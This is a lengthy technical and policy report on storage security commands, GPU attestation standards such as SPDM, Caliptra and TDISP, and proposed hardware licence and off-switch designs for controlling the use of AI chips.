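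Network Computing's *Trusted Computing Standard Coming To The SAN--And The Sneakernet* (2006) reports that in 2005 Seagate launched a laptop drive that encrypted all its data. The TCG later published Opal, a specification for such drives. A computer needs the new commands to manage an Opal drive. Seagate tells customers in a manual for its SATA models (SATA is the modern form of ATA) that the computer must be able to send Trusted Send and Trusted Receive to use the security features. The protection depends on the drive's firmware, which has sometimes been flawed. In 2018 researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands reported that they could recover data from several encrypting solid-state drives without the password.

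Besides encryption, the TCG's plans included "trusted attachment" of drives to particular computers, eWeek reported. Michael Willett, a Seagate researcher who helped to lead the TCG's storage group, told BetaNews (*Seagate*, 2006) that a drive could be "a general-purpose security environment", with a protected area behind a "privileged set of commands". In Seagate's version, the drive authenticates a program before giving it access to a secure partition. A password manager could store the owner's keys in that partition, and a film player could use it to hide keys from the owner. CPRM had needed a hidden area for much the same purpose as the film player.

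### Why Linux blocks the ATA commands

On 23 January 2008, Linux's developers merged a patch by Alan Cox, then at Red Hat, that turned the ATA commands off by default (Cox, 2008). The patch changed *libata*, the part of Linux that communicates with ATA drives. When a program tries to send a drive one of the four codes, Linux returns an error instead of passing the command on. To lift the block, the user has to start the computer with the `libata.allow_tpm` setting. The name refers to the trusted platform module (TPM), the TCG's security chip for PCs, although a drive does not need a TPM to use the commands.

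The patch also makes Linux print a warning when it finds a drive with these features, saying that the drive "supports DRM functions" and may not be fully accessible. (DRM, or digital rights management, is the usual name for copy protection and similar controls.) Linux already printed the same warning for CompactFlash memory cards with CPRM. A drive bought purely for encryption also triggers the warning, because Linux checks only whether the drive has the commands.

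One of Cox's reasons was compatibility. The new ATA standard reused a bit that older drives had set to indicate an unrelated feature, so Linux would have misread what the new drives could do.

Cox also wanted to give users a way to opt out of the TCG's features. The TCG's stated goal was that users could turn them off, but in the drafts of the time this depended on a second feature that drives did not have to include. A drive without it might have offered no way to opt out when the computer started, so Cox's filter provided one in software.

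Cox's broadest concern was that the commands were "an essentially uncontrolled encrypted 'back door' between applications and the disk". "Back door" is a little strong for documented commands that anyone can block by their command codes, but he was right that if a program and a drive encrypt their messages, the operating system can't tell what they are doing. A program could then change the drive's settings without the user intending it.

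He did not remove the commands altogether, because he expected makers of digital video recorders to want them "to lock up content". So two years after T10 had approved the TCG's commands for security, at least one senior Linux developer saw them as a likely tool for copy protection.

Cox's filter does for the TCG's commands what Hedrick had planned seven years earlier to do for CPRM. It takes little computation because it only compares each command with a short range of known codes. This supports Hedrick's preference for public codes over private ones.

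The filter makes the encryption harder to set up. Dell's *Encrypting Your Ubuntu Operating System Using a SED Hard Drive* tells owners to edit the computer's start-up settings and reboot before they begin. In 2019, Weigelt proposed in *drivers* that administrators be able to change the setting while the computer was running. The filter is still on by default, and ArchWiki's *Self-encrypting drives*, a guide by Linux users, tells owners of SATA drives to turn it off. NVMe drives are unaffected because the filter covers only ATA.

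The setting also cannot allow some security protocols and block others, because Linux checks the command's code but ignores the protocol number inside it. An owner who enables drive encryption therefore also allows TrustedFlash and any private protocol. A finer filter could allow the TCG's protocol numbers and block the rest, but it could not distinguish a password manager from a film player if both used a TCG protocol and encrypted their messages.

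### Why T10 accepted what T13 had refused

T10 and T13 are different committees, so the two votes are not perfectly comparable, but many companies sat on both. Adaptec, LSI Logic, Maxtor and Western Digital had all voted against Stevens's proposal, and all four sent representatives to the T10 working group in January 2006. No member voted against the security commands at the full meeting that followed, though those four companies may have abstained or been absent.

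The minutes and proposals best support the explanation that more people had a use for the new commands. The tape group asked for changes, got them and adopted the result within a week. Stevens's commands, by contrast, had been associated mainly with copy protection.

The involvement of an outside body, the TCG, also helped, though the evidence for this is less direct. The TCG took on the work that Stevens had wanted to leave to manufacturers, and it could offer a single specification instead of the many private ones that Stevens's approach would have produced. The record shows that T10 divided the work this way, but not that any member voted yes because of it.

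A respectable purpose probably made the commands easier to support. By 2006 the TCG was talking publicly about stolen laptops, and Seagate was selling an encrypting drive. But that can't fully explain the first vote, in July 2004, when T10 reserved two codes for a proposal that described its purpose only as "a horizontal security product". The low threshold may matter more for that vote, since T10 needed only an ordinary majority to reserve the codes. Stevens's proposal would have passed under the same rule, by eight votes to seven.

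The list of supported protocols made the commands better for owners, but there is no sign that it won any votes. Houlder added it only after T10 had reserved the codes, and Stevens's proposal also had an identifier that software could read.

The claim that the commands passed because fewer people were watching is also only an inference. The TCG was controversial. Schoen (2004), in *EFF Comments on TCG Design, Implementation and Usage Principles 0.95*, described "intense criticism" of the group online, but that criticism was about the TPM, and Schoen was writing eleven weeks after T10 had reserved its two codes. EFF had joined T13 in 2001 to fight copy protection, but nobody from EFF is on the attendance lists of T10's working group for July 2004 or January 2006. A public campaign might have changed the result of the first vote, in which fewer than half the members voted in favour, but changing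 the result of the second, in 2006, would have been harder. Even if nine of the 32 organisations in favour had switched sides, the commands would still have had two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of half the membership.

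## What accelerator standards contain today

Most data-centre accelerators plug into a host computer, much as a drive does. Published standards let the host check an accelerator's identity and firmware, encrypt the traffic between them, and keep a cloud customer's data from the cloud's operator. Their stated purpose is to protect data and firmware, not to limit what an accelerator may compute. But a standard published in December 2025 lets a device require a signed permission before it carries out certain requests, and other organisations can write the rules for those permissions.

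### How a host questions a GPU

The host puts its questions in a protocol called SPDM. DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), now at version 1.4, defines the messages. DMTF is an industry association that writes standards for managing computers, and engineers from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Google and Alibaba contributed to this one. It covers any two devices, but a host and a GPU that supported all the relevant features would proceed like this:

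1. The host sends three requests to find out which versions of SPDM the GPU supports, which optional features it has, and which cryptographic algorithms they have in common.

2. The host requests the GPU's certificates. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. The chain starts with an authority that the host already trusts. Each certificate vouches for the next, down to the GPU's own key.

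3. The host sends a challenge containing a nonce, a number used once so that nobody can replay an old answer. The GPU signs it, and the host checks the signature against the certificate. An impostor with a copy of the certificate would fail here because it lacks the private key.

4. The host requests measurements. The GPU returns short fingerprints of its firmware and settings, which it can also sign. The host compares them with known-good values.

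5. The host and the GPU agree on a secret key. The GPU signs a record of the exchange so that nobody in between can substitute a different key. After a final check that both sides saw the same messages, they encrypt what they send.

The secret in step 5 never crosses the link. In the traditional method, both sides know a large prime $p$ and a number $g$. The host picks a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a \bmod p$, the remainder when $g^a$ is divided by $p$. The GPU picks a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b \bmod p$. Each side raises the number it received to its own secret power, so both arrive at $g^{ab} \bmod p$. An eavesdropper who sees both messages cannot feasibly compute this number. A large quantum computer could, so version 1.4 also offers ML-KEM, a replacement designed to resist quantum attacks.

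Most of this is optional. SPDM 1.4 defines 30 requests, but a device only has to answer the three in step 1 and be able to report errors. A GPU could therefore conform to the standard without being able to prove its identity. Products also lag behind the specification. OpenPRoT's *SPDM*, part of an open design for secure firmware, requires the protocol for attestation but uses version 1.2, from 2021, as its baseline.

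The measurements describe the GPU at only one moment. A host can partly make up for this by subscribing to notifications that the GPU sends when its measurements change. DMTF leaves "individual policy decisions" outside the specification, so the host's policy determines how it responds to a bad measurement.

The GPU can also use SPDM to authenticate the host, with the same kind of certificates. A maker could use this to sell GPUs that work only with approved hosts, but it would have to add that rule in its own firmware.

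### The circuit that signs the answer

A signed measurement is only as trustworthy as the circuit that produces it. Caliptra is an open design for that circuit, a root of trust that chipmakers can build into their own products. Microsoft founded it with AMD, Google and Nvidia in 2022 at the Open Compute Project, where companies share designs for data-centre hardware. That project still publishes the major revisions, but the code and working documents now belong to the CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group. The alliance's current text is revision 2.1.

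CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* describes a design meant for large data-centre chips, including GPUs. The design gives a chip an identity, measures the firmware as the chip starts, and supports attestation. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2023), an outside audit that Microsoft commissioned, also lists authorising firmware updates among the design's main uses. The design is public, so anyone can look for flaws or hidden functions in it, but checking that a finished chip matches the design is much harder.

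Microsoft reports that a newer version supports ownership transfers and lets the owner endorse the code the chip runs. This gives the buyer their own key, which the owner of a licensed GPU would lack.

Caliptra also features in a proposal to restrict chip owners. Ansari describes a proposal by Petrie and colleagues for a "guarantee processor", which would monitor everything going into and out of an AI chip and enforce limits on it. Petrie and colleagues recommend Caliptra or OpenTitan, a similar open design, as the processor's root of trust.

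CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a proposal for Caliptra to also supply the encryption keys for a chip's other parts, including its memory and its link to the host. The aim is to secure chips that several customers share. But a circuit that supplies the memory's key could also withhold it, so someone could later build an off switch on the same design.

### Hiding a customer's data from the operator

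Cloud customers often rent a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares physical hardware with others. A confidential virtual machine runs in a trusted execution environment. The environment's protection does not automatically extend to a GPU, which is a separate device.

TDISP extends a trusted execution environment (TEE) to attached devices, such as accelerators. The standard comes from PCI-SIG, which maintains PCI Express, the connection that most accelerators use. *TEE Device Interface Secure Protocol (TDISP) for PCIe and CXL* (Solomon, 2023) describes it as an optional addition that had been in development for almost two years. It is now a chapter of the PCI Express specification, which has reached revision 7.0.

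TDISP builds on two older PCI Express features, device authentication and link encryption, according to *PCI/TSM*, a set of changes to Linux. The virtual machine retrieves the GPU's identity and configuration and decides whether to trust it. If the machine trusts the GPU, the GPU can access the machine's private memory directly, which AMD says can improve performance. The GPU must keep the customer's data and work isolated from the host's software.

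TDISP restricts the holder of the hardware, because it prevents the operator from seeing what a customer is doing on the GPU. But the operator decides whether to offer the service, and the isolation works the same way whatever the customer computes. TDISP also makes model restrictions harder to enforce, because an operator who can't see inside a virtual machine can't check which model it is running. Such a restriction would have to be enforced inside the GPU or the protected software.

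### A standard for signed permissions

SPDM Authorization is the closest thing to a general usage control. DMTF's *All Published Versions of DSP0289* dates version 1.0 to 8 December 2025. DMTF (2025) announced it as a way for a device to verify that a requester "has permission to access protected functions", and hopes its partner organisations and the wider industry will adopt it.

An October 2025 draft of DMTF's *SPDM Authorization Specification* describes how a device controls access to protected resources. The device stores public keys for at least eight parties, each with a policy that describes what the key's holder may do and can include an expiry date. When one of those parties wants to use a protected resource, the device sends it a challenge, which the party signs together with its request. The device then checks the signature against the stored key and the request against the policy.

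A protected resource can be any hardware or software that "requires authorization before being used". A presentation by DMTF (2025) gives modest examples, such as replacing a certificate or activating new firmware. DMTF's own policy format covers only the commands in the specification. But each policy starts with the identity of the organisation that defined it, and that organisation decides what the rest of the policy means.

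A maker could build a compute licence from these parts. The maker would define a policy that allowed full speed until a set date and install a regulator's public key at the factory. The regulator would sign a renewal every few months, and the host would pass it to the device. The standard allows this relay because a party that does not support SPDM can work through a host that does.

The standard has no way to meter computation or to slow the chip down if the renewal doesn't arrive, and these are the difficult parts. In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering as "requires R&D", a grade for plausible ideas with no working prototype.

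DMTF designed the system with customers in mind. It defines the owner as a user who possesses or rents the device, such as a data-centre administrator or cloud tenant, and generally excludes manufacturers and resellers. The commands include TAKE_OWNERSHIP and one that resets authorisation to its defaults.

The same draft lets a party lock its own key and policy if that policy permits it, after which no other party can change or unlock them. DMTF urges caution because the standard provides no way to recover a locked key. Locking could work against owners. If a maker installed a regulator's key and locked it before sale, the buyer couldn't alter it with the ordinary commands. A reset wouldn't help either if the maker had made that key one of the defaults.

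### Rules inside vendor-defined messages

None of SPDM's 30 requests sets a licence, a compute limit or a list of permitted models. But one of them, VENDOR_DEFINED_REQUEST, can carry any content a manufacturer chooses, so a manufacturer could also use it to send such rules without using the Authorization standard.

The message starts with a number for a registry, such as PCI-SIG's list of companies, followed by the company's number in that registry, the length and the contents. The ordinary form holds up to 65,535 bytes, and a larger form holds about four gigabytes. A signed licence would need a few hundred bytes. The ordinary form could hold a list of about 2,000 permitted models, each identified by a 32-byte fingerprint.

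Someone monitoring the host could see which company defined the message, but not necessarily what the message did. The same is true of private protocol numbers on drives.

Standards bodies can also use these messages. DMTF has assigned numbers to the Trusted Computing Group and PCI-SIG, among others. Either could define a licence message for accelerators without asking DMTF for a new command, just as the Trusted Computing Group defines messages that drives receive through T10's commands.

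### Who would write the standard

DMTF is the obvious body to define the messages, since it already has a format for policies and a working relationship with the Trusted Computing Group, PCI-SIG and the main storage organisations. Its specifications provide the means to enforce policies, but others decide what the policies are. DMTF might therefore standardise how a chip receives a compute limit, but a government or treaty organisation would have to choose the limit.

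Makers would have a large say in any of these bodies. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) explains that anyone may contribute to the design, but that AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, all of which design AI chips, decide major technical issues. Decisions need a three-quarters vote, so any two of the four can block a change. At DMTF, the contributors to SPDM include engineers from Alibaba, a Chinese company, who would have little reason to help with a licence meant to enforce American export rules.

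A regulator would also need to receive a GPU's signed answers remotely, whereas SPDM runs between two devices. A draft circulating at the IETF, the internet's main standards body, proposes a common format for a device's evidence about itself. The format would help a remote verifier identify a GPU and its firmware, but it does not limit how the GPU is used.

If a government wanted a licence for accelerators, it could negotiate private messages with each maker or ask for a public specification. A public specification would let owners find out what a licence message could make their chips do. Researchers could look for flaws before they reached millions of chips, and Linux could block the messages or warn users about them, as it does for the security commands on ATA drives. One licence format could also work on chips from several makers, but a flaw in the shared design could affect all of those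 makers at once.

A public specification would also make the control easier to require by law, because legislators could cite an existing document and makers would find it harder to argue that the demand was impractical. An industry specification can gain official standing, as SPDM did in February 2026 when ISO/IEC published it as an international standard, *Information technology — Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026).

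Gilmore saw this danger in 2001, when copy protection's backers needed many competing drive makers to agree. It is a weaker argument against a public specification for accelerators, because a few companies design most of the advanced chips. A government could get controls into many of those chips by pressuring one or two companies, without a standard. Refusing to write one would therefore protect owners less than it did with drives, and they would lose the chance to inspect the control. Hedrick's preference for a visible function over a hidden one is the stronger position here, though a public specification can't rule out other, private messages in the same chip.

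## Licences that a chip needs in order to compute

SPDM Authorization could deliver a signed permission to a GPU, but the GPU would still need a mechanism to count the work and act when the permission ran out. Researchers have published several designs for this mechanism since 2024. The simplest needs only new firmware, while the most demanding would place thousands of tiny locks across the chip.

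### RAND's offline licensing

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND called the idea "offline licensing" in a 2024 paper on technical measures that might allow makers to export chips otherwise restricted by US rules. The chip counts its work and slows to 1% of its normal performance when it reaches the limit set by its licence. A job that normally takes a day would then take more than three months, and a smuggled cluster of 10,000 GPUs would do the work of 100.

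According to Ansari, chipmakers could build the meter by adapting the performance counters in current AI chips and adding logic that takes a maximum from the licence. Ansari considers this the cheapest way to build a meter but also the weakest, because the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through the firmware.

"Offline" means the chip checks the licence itself, without contacting a server. The owner can obtain the licence by any means, including email, and carry it into a data centre that has no internet connection.

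A chip's owner controls what reaches it and could block a "stop" message from an authority that wants to disable the chip. If the owner blocks a licence renewal, however, the chip shuts down when its current licence lapses. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that a licence that lapses is the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

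The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) proposed much the same thing under the name "operating licenses". It called for a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip, but suggested that chips that only showed evidence of tampering might be enough where inspectors could visit occasionally. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) contrasts offline licensing with another RAND option, which would limit only how many GPUs could work together, and calls that option much narrower and less controversial.

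The security blog struct (2024) describes the RAND and CNAS proposals as conceptually very similar to DRM. The comparison is fair, since both let someone other than the owner limit what a device does. But a compute licence covers all the work a chip does, whereas CPRM would have affected only protected files and left the drive usable for everything else.

### What became of Intel On Demand

RAND's report cites Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Intel shipped some server processors with certain features switched off and charged customers to activate them. TechSpot lists six of these features, including an accelerator for analysing data in memory and the SGX trusted execution environment. Customers could pay once to enable a feature permanently or buy a licence billed by use, as Tom's Hardware explains in *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*.

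The usage-based licence is the closer match to RAND's scheme, but it differs in two large ways. A Xeon without a licence still worked as an ordinary processor, whereas a GPU without one would lose nearly all its speed. Intel also stood to lose only some revenue if a customer got round the check, whereas a licence meant to stop a hostile government or a criminal group from training a model has to withstand people who will spend far more on defeating it.

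Intel appears to have discontinued On Demand. It archived the scheme's public code on 10 November 2025 and removed most of the documents from its website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the scheme covered the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon processors and is absent from Xeon 6. Intel had tried something similar about fifteen years earlier with the Intel Upgrade Service, which let buyers of a cheap Pentium pay to improve it.

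Customers objected to paying for circuits already inside processors they had bought, and TechRadar attributes the closure of Intel On Demand to that objection. Tom's Hardware says only that it is unclear whether On Demand was ever widely adopted. Ansari, writing five months after Intel archived the code, still repeats RAND's view that the product was "commercially viable". The evidence supports only the narrower claim that a large chipmaker could build licensed features into a processor and put it on sale.

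Buyers' dislike of On Demand would matter less if a government made licences compulsory, because rival chipmakers under the same law could not offer chips that work without one. Buyers might still look for such chips from a maker outside that government's reach.

### A licence check added by a firmware update

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, tried to find the smallest change that would work. In this design, a licence is a short file that a regulator signs. It contains the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's circuits. Petrie's example licence allows $10^{15}$ cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days.

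When the chip starts, its firmware looks in memory for a licence. It checks that the identity number matches, that the allowance is a sensible amount and that the signature is valid under the regulator's public key. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before, so the chip stores only the highest number instead of a list of every old licence. If the licence passes, the firmware records its number, adds the cycles to the chip's allowance and starts counting down. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it does not compute at all, which is stricter than RAND's 1%.

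The design depends on three security features:

- The chip must run only firmware that the maker has signed.
- It must refuse to go back to older firmware. The maker signed the older versions too, so their signatures are still valid, but they contain no licence check.
- It needs memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner cannot rewrite, so that it can record which licences it has used.

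Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions the first two. Petrie infers the third, because a chip needs memory of that kind to record which firmware versions are too old. The brief does not specify how much of this memory is free. Petrie suggests storing the record in fuses, each of which holds one bit and cannot be reset, and guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence used one fuse, 100 fuses would allow a new licence about every 18 days over a five-year chip life. In this design the chip also loses any unused allowance when powered off, so every restart would use another fuse.

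For chips without enough of this memory, Petrie suggests that the chip generate a request containing a nonce, which the owner forwards to the regulator to sign. The chip then doesn't need a permanent record of old licences. The embedded off-switch, described below, works this way.

A firmware design is attractive mainly because it could reach chips that makers have already sold. But the owners would have to install the update, which would not benefit them and could stop their chips from working. Petrie suggests requiring the update by law, or making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. These measures would work on a cloud company that buys new GPUs every year, but would have little effect on someone with smuggled GPUs and no warranty. The problem is smaller for new chips because the maker can load the firmware at the factory and block older versions before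 the sale.

Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version about six. The task looked simpler than Nvidia's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip would not have to recognise what it was computing. A regulator could issue the same licences to later chips with better hardware protection, so work on the firmware version would not be wasted. Petrie acknowledged that without hardware changes the check would be vulnerable to physical attack, but argued that such attacks might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

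### FlexHEG: a second processor in a sealed enclosure

FlexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee", is a design for chips whose owners may physically attack them. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) described an early form. A three-part report commissioned by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency followed in 2025.

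In the full design, the maker seals the AI chip and its memory in an enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. This processor can enforce a licence by blocking the AI chip's traffic. If anyone tampers with the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the device's secrets, including the private key it uses to sign statements about itself, so that an opened device cannot pass as an intact one. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing fuses in it. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

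The amount of new hardware required can vary. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers making the guarantee processor a small, separate piece of silicon or part of an existing one. An early version might use a server's network card to supervise all the GPUs in that server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of the enclosure.

The design is "flexible" because the rules are in firmware that an authorised party can update. A licence could cover all or only some uses of the chip, such as very large training runs. The guarantee processor might also block the chip unless the owner installed a firmware update about every three months. Petrie and colleagues present this as a way to keep security fixes and rules current. In practice it is another licence, because whoever signs the updates could shut the chip down by withholding one.

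Unlike the firmware design, FlexHEG could let a device fall back to a fixed set of permitted work when its licence lapses. Petrie and colleagues compare this baseline to a "bill of rights". It might, for example, always allow computation on clusters too small to be dangerous. A hospital with a few GPUs could then keep working at full speed through an outage at the licence issuer, whereas RAND's scheme would leave it with 1% of that speed. But the baseline has to be right the first time, because owners who benefited from a loophole could decline the update that closed it.

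The whole design depends on one enclosure and one processor, which Ansari calls a single point of failure. Ansari also notes that nobody has published how much passing all its traffic through the guarantee processor would slow the chip. The slowdown could decide whether anyone builds the design, because GPUs training a large model constantly exchange data. Petrie and colleagues expect that very strong physical security could take several years to achieve, and that early versions may have to be less secure.

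### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, September 2025) proposes that the maker spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, among the chip's ordinary ones, rather than rely on a single strong enclosure. Each block would do a simple but necessary job, such as sending a packet of data left or right according to its address. A block without a current licence would stop doing its job, and the chip's results would be wrong.

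Each block works independently, in five steps:

1. **Nonce.** The block generates a random 128-bit number. A controller on the chip collects these nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authoriser, which might be a regulator.

2. **Signature check.** The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce and returns it. The block checks that the licence matches its current nonce and that the signature fits the authoriser's public key.

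3. **Allowance.** If both checks succeed, the block adds a set amount to its allowance, which is zero whenever the chip powers on.

4. **Countdown.** The block subtracts one from the allowance for every operation it performs.

5. **Halt.** At zero, the block stops the job it controls until another valid licence arrives.

The controller that carries the messages does not have to be secure. If it altered a licence, the signature would no longer match, and if it lost one, the block would run out of allowance. The blocks in the main design also hold only the public key, so they contain no secret for an attacker to extract. Because the maker builds this key into the circuit, nobody can replace it in a chip already sold, even if a thief obtains the matching private key.

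Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Engineers have built such circuits with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors a gate that makes 36,000, which Petrie rounds up to 40,000. For 10,000 blocks on an H100, which has 80 billion transistors, the share is

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 40{,}000}{80{,}000{,}000{,}000} = 0.005 = 0.5\%.$$

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block would barely be enough once designers add protection against physical tampering, which has required much extra circuitry in smartcards and payment terminals. But even blocks five times as large would use only 2.5% of the chip's transistors. Petrie expects the chip's physical design to be a bigger problem, because engineers would have to fit thousands of extra blocks among circuits with strict timing requirements.

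The random nonce is what prevents an owner from using a licence twice. Petrie estimates the chance that a new nonce matches one for which the authoriser has already issued a licence, assuming a million chips, two licences a day for each block and five years of use. With 10,000 blocks in each chip, the number of old licences is

$$10^4 \times 10^6 \times 2 \times 365 \times 5 \approx 3.65 \times 10^{13}.$$

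There are $2^{128}$, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$, possible nonces, so the chance of a match is roughly 1 in $10^{25}$. Petrie's footnote gives the same result but assumes 1,000 blocks per chip. That would mean a tenth as many licences and a chance of about 1 in $10^{26}$, so the 1,000 is probably a typo for 10,000. The chance that any two nonces match at any time in the five years is larger, about 2 in a trillion, but still negligible. These figures assume that the nonces are truly random, so Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block.

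Under the same assumptions, licensing seems to require more data and more signing than the paper suggests. Petrie estimates that the nonces leaving each chip take up about 10 kilobytes, but 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes come to 160 kilobytes. Petrie recognises that operators of isolated data centres may worry about what else such a message could carry out of the facility. For a million chips, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second.

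### Many locks or one strong box

Petrie argues that embedded blocks give the defender an advantage, because an attacker would have to get past thousands of them on each chip without damaging the circuits around them. In computer security the attacker usually has the advantage, because a single successful attack is enough. The goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so an attack that took weeks of laboratory work on a single chip would not defeat it.

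This argument is strong against attacks that an attacker must repeat on each block, but weaker against a design flaw, which all 10,000 identical blocks would share. Petrie therefore proposes mixing several kinds of block in each chip, some using signatures designed to resist quantum computers and others using secret keys.

One kind of licence would use no cryptography. The block and the authoriser would share 10,000 secret bits, each nonce would select 50 of them, and the licence would have to contain those 50. Monthly renewals and occasional restarts might use about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most 5,000 bits. A forger who had seen all those licences would know about half of the next 50 bits and would have to guess the other 25. Trying all $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) combinations would take about a year with a one-second delay per attempt.

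Ansari prefers the enclosed design for verifying international agreements because engineers can concentrate their defences in one place, whereas the embedded blocks are exposed across the chip. Ansari also thinks a state is more likely to corrupt the design or manufacture of a whole production run than to attack chips one at a time. Neither many blocks nor a strong enclosure would stop such corruption. Petrie proposes auditing the design and taking apart a sample of finished chips, which only works if the parties agree on who may inspect them.

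The large number of blocks also creates a reliability problem. For example, if one block in a million were faulty, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would contain a faulty one. Petrie expects makers to manage this with the methods they already use for other components.

Lost connections are harder to handle. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, so that owners have time to restore communication, and emergency delivery by satellite or on a hand-carried storage device. But a long licence does not help a chip that restarts while disconnected, because its allowance resets to zero. A power cut that also took down the connection to the authoriser could leave a whole data centre unable to compute until someone delivered new licences.

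### What has been built

Many of the parts needed for a licence check already exist, including the H100's counters and signed firmware and Intel's licensed processor features. Engineering papers have for years described compact circuits for checking signatures and generating random numbers. No AI accelerator combines these parts into a licence check that can withstand tampering by the chip's owner.

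Ansari's taxonomy, published in April 2026, rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms for governing AI. It grades on-chip metering as "requires R&D", which lies between "near-term" (needs engineering work but no fundamental research) and "speculative" (has no clear route to being built).

| Part of a licensing system | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Licences built on the security features of existing chips | Near-term |
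| A meter on the chip that counts operations | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG's verified claims about use | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The ratings rest on public documents, so a chipmaker could be further along in private. Later work does not obviously change them. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, wrote in August that hardware mechanisms "now prototype" this kind of enforcement, but the licensing and FlexHEG papers they cite are proposals. Their own paper is a mathematical model of who should decide an AI agent's compute budget. People who benefit from the agent and people it harms would contribute for or against it, and the net support would determine the budget, up to a safety ceiling that support could not raise. A signed licence would then enforce the budget.

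Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop a full hardware system, and that the chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If the firms began in January 2027, the first chips would be ready between mid-2028 and early 2031, and widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Ansari worries that this may be too late. Governments could require such a control because a few companies in a few countries now make nearly all advanced chips, but China is investing heavily to end its dependence on them.

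Older chips without the control would keep working, though their share of total computing power might shrink quickly. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of all Nvidia chips in use doubles every ten months. If that growth continued for four years after every new chip had a licence check, the older chips would provide less than 4% of the total. However, people could still use them to train anything they could have trained on them four years earlier.

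### What a licence can count

A chip can count only what happens inside it, and every measure it could use is incomplete. Clock cycles are easy to count and roughly track how long a chip is in use, but they reveal little about how much work it does, since a chip waiting for data can use up cycles as fast as a busy one. Operations are closer to what regulators care about, because laws such as the EU AI Act set their thresholds in operations. However, operations are harder to meter securely, and a security block counts only the operations that pass through it.

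Neither measure tracks the date. A licence for a fixed number of cycles does not run out while the chip is switched off, so an owner could save licences and use them after a regulator had stopped issuing new ones. Petrie's firmware paper suggests that regulators could ask for attestation that a chip had used its old licences before granting more. A licence that expires on a set date would need a clock that the owner could not stop or set back.

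The meter on one chip also cannot measure the size of a project that runs on many chips. The Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A run of that size, spread evenly over 100,000 chips, comes to $10^{21}$ operations per chip. Each meter would show the same total if every chip had instead run an unrelated job of $10^{21}$ operations. To distinguish the two cases, the chips would have to exchange signed records of what they had worked on together. FlexHEG's guarantee processors could do this in principle, but a simple licence check could not.

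None of these designs can detect the purpose of a computation. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips that search a computer system for security flaws, where the computation is the same whether the user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. A regulator can ask about purpose on the application form, as Petrie's firmware paper suggests, and refuse a licence to an applicant it doesn't believe. But once the regulator has issued the licence, the chip will count down at the same rate whether or not the applicant was honest. A device can distinguish permitted from forbidden work only if the computations differ technically.

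## Limits on particular kinds of computation

A chip could slow one kind of work without slowing others if that work had a recognisable technical pattern. Cryptocurrency mining has one, and from February 2021 Nvidia sold gaming GPUs that recognised the most popular kind of mining and ran it at about half speed. Researchers have since trained software to recognise AI training from a GPU's power use and other readings. The software works well unless users disguise what they are doing, which makes it less reliable. Other proposals would limit the fast links between chips, or the parts of a chip's memory that language models need most, without having to recognise the work.

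### Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining

Until 2022, the cryptocurrency Ethereum rewarded people for computing power. Miners competed to solve puzzles by trial and error, which GPUs do quickly. The number of guesses, or hashes, per second is called the hash rate. By early 2021, miners were buying up gaming GPUs during a chip shortage.

On 18 February 2021 Nvidia announced a limiter on Ethereum mining for its next card, the GeForce RTX 3060. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) explained that the card's driver, the software that operates it, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's algorithm and cut the hash rate by around 50%. Notebookcheck gave the limited speed as 25 million hashes a second, down from 45 to 50 million. The limiter did not affect other kinds of mining, as ITPro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining*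 pointed out. Nvidia also announced a separate range of cards without display outputs for miners, so it could still sell to both gamers and miners.

Ethereum mining was about as easy to limit as a workload can be, because every miner had to run the same algorithm. The network would have rejected answers from a different one.

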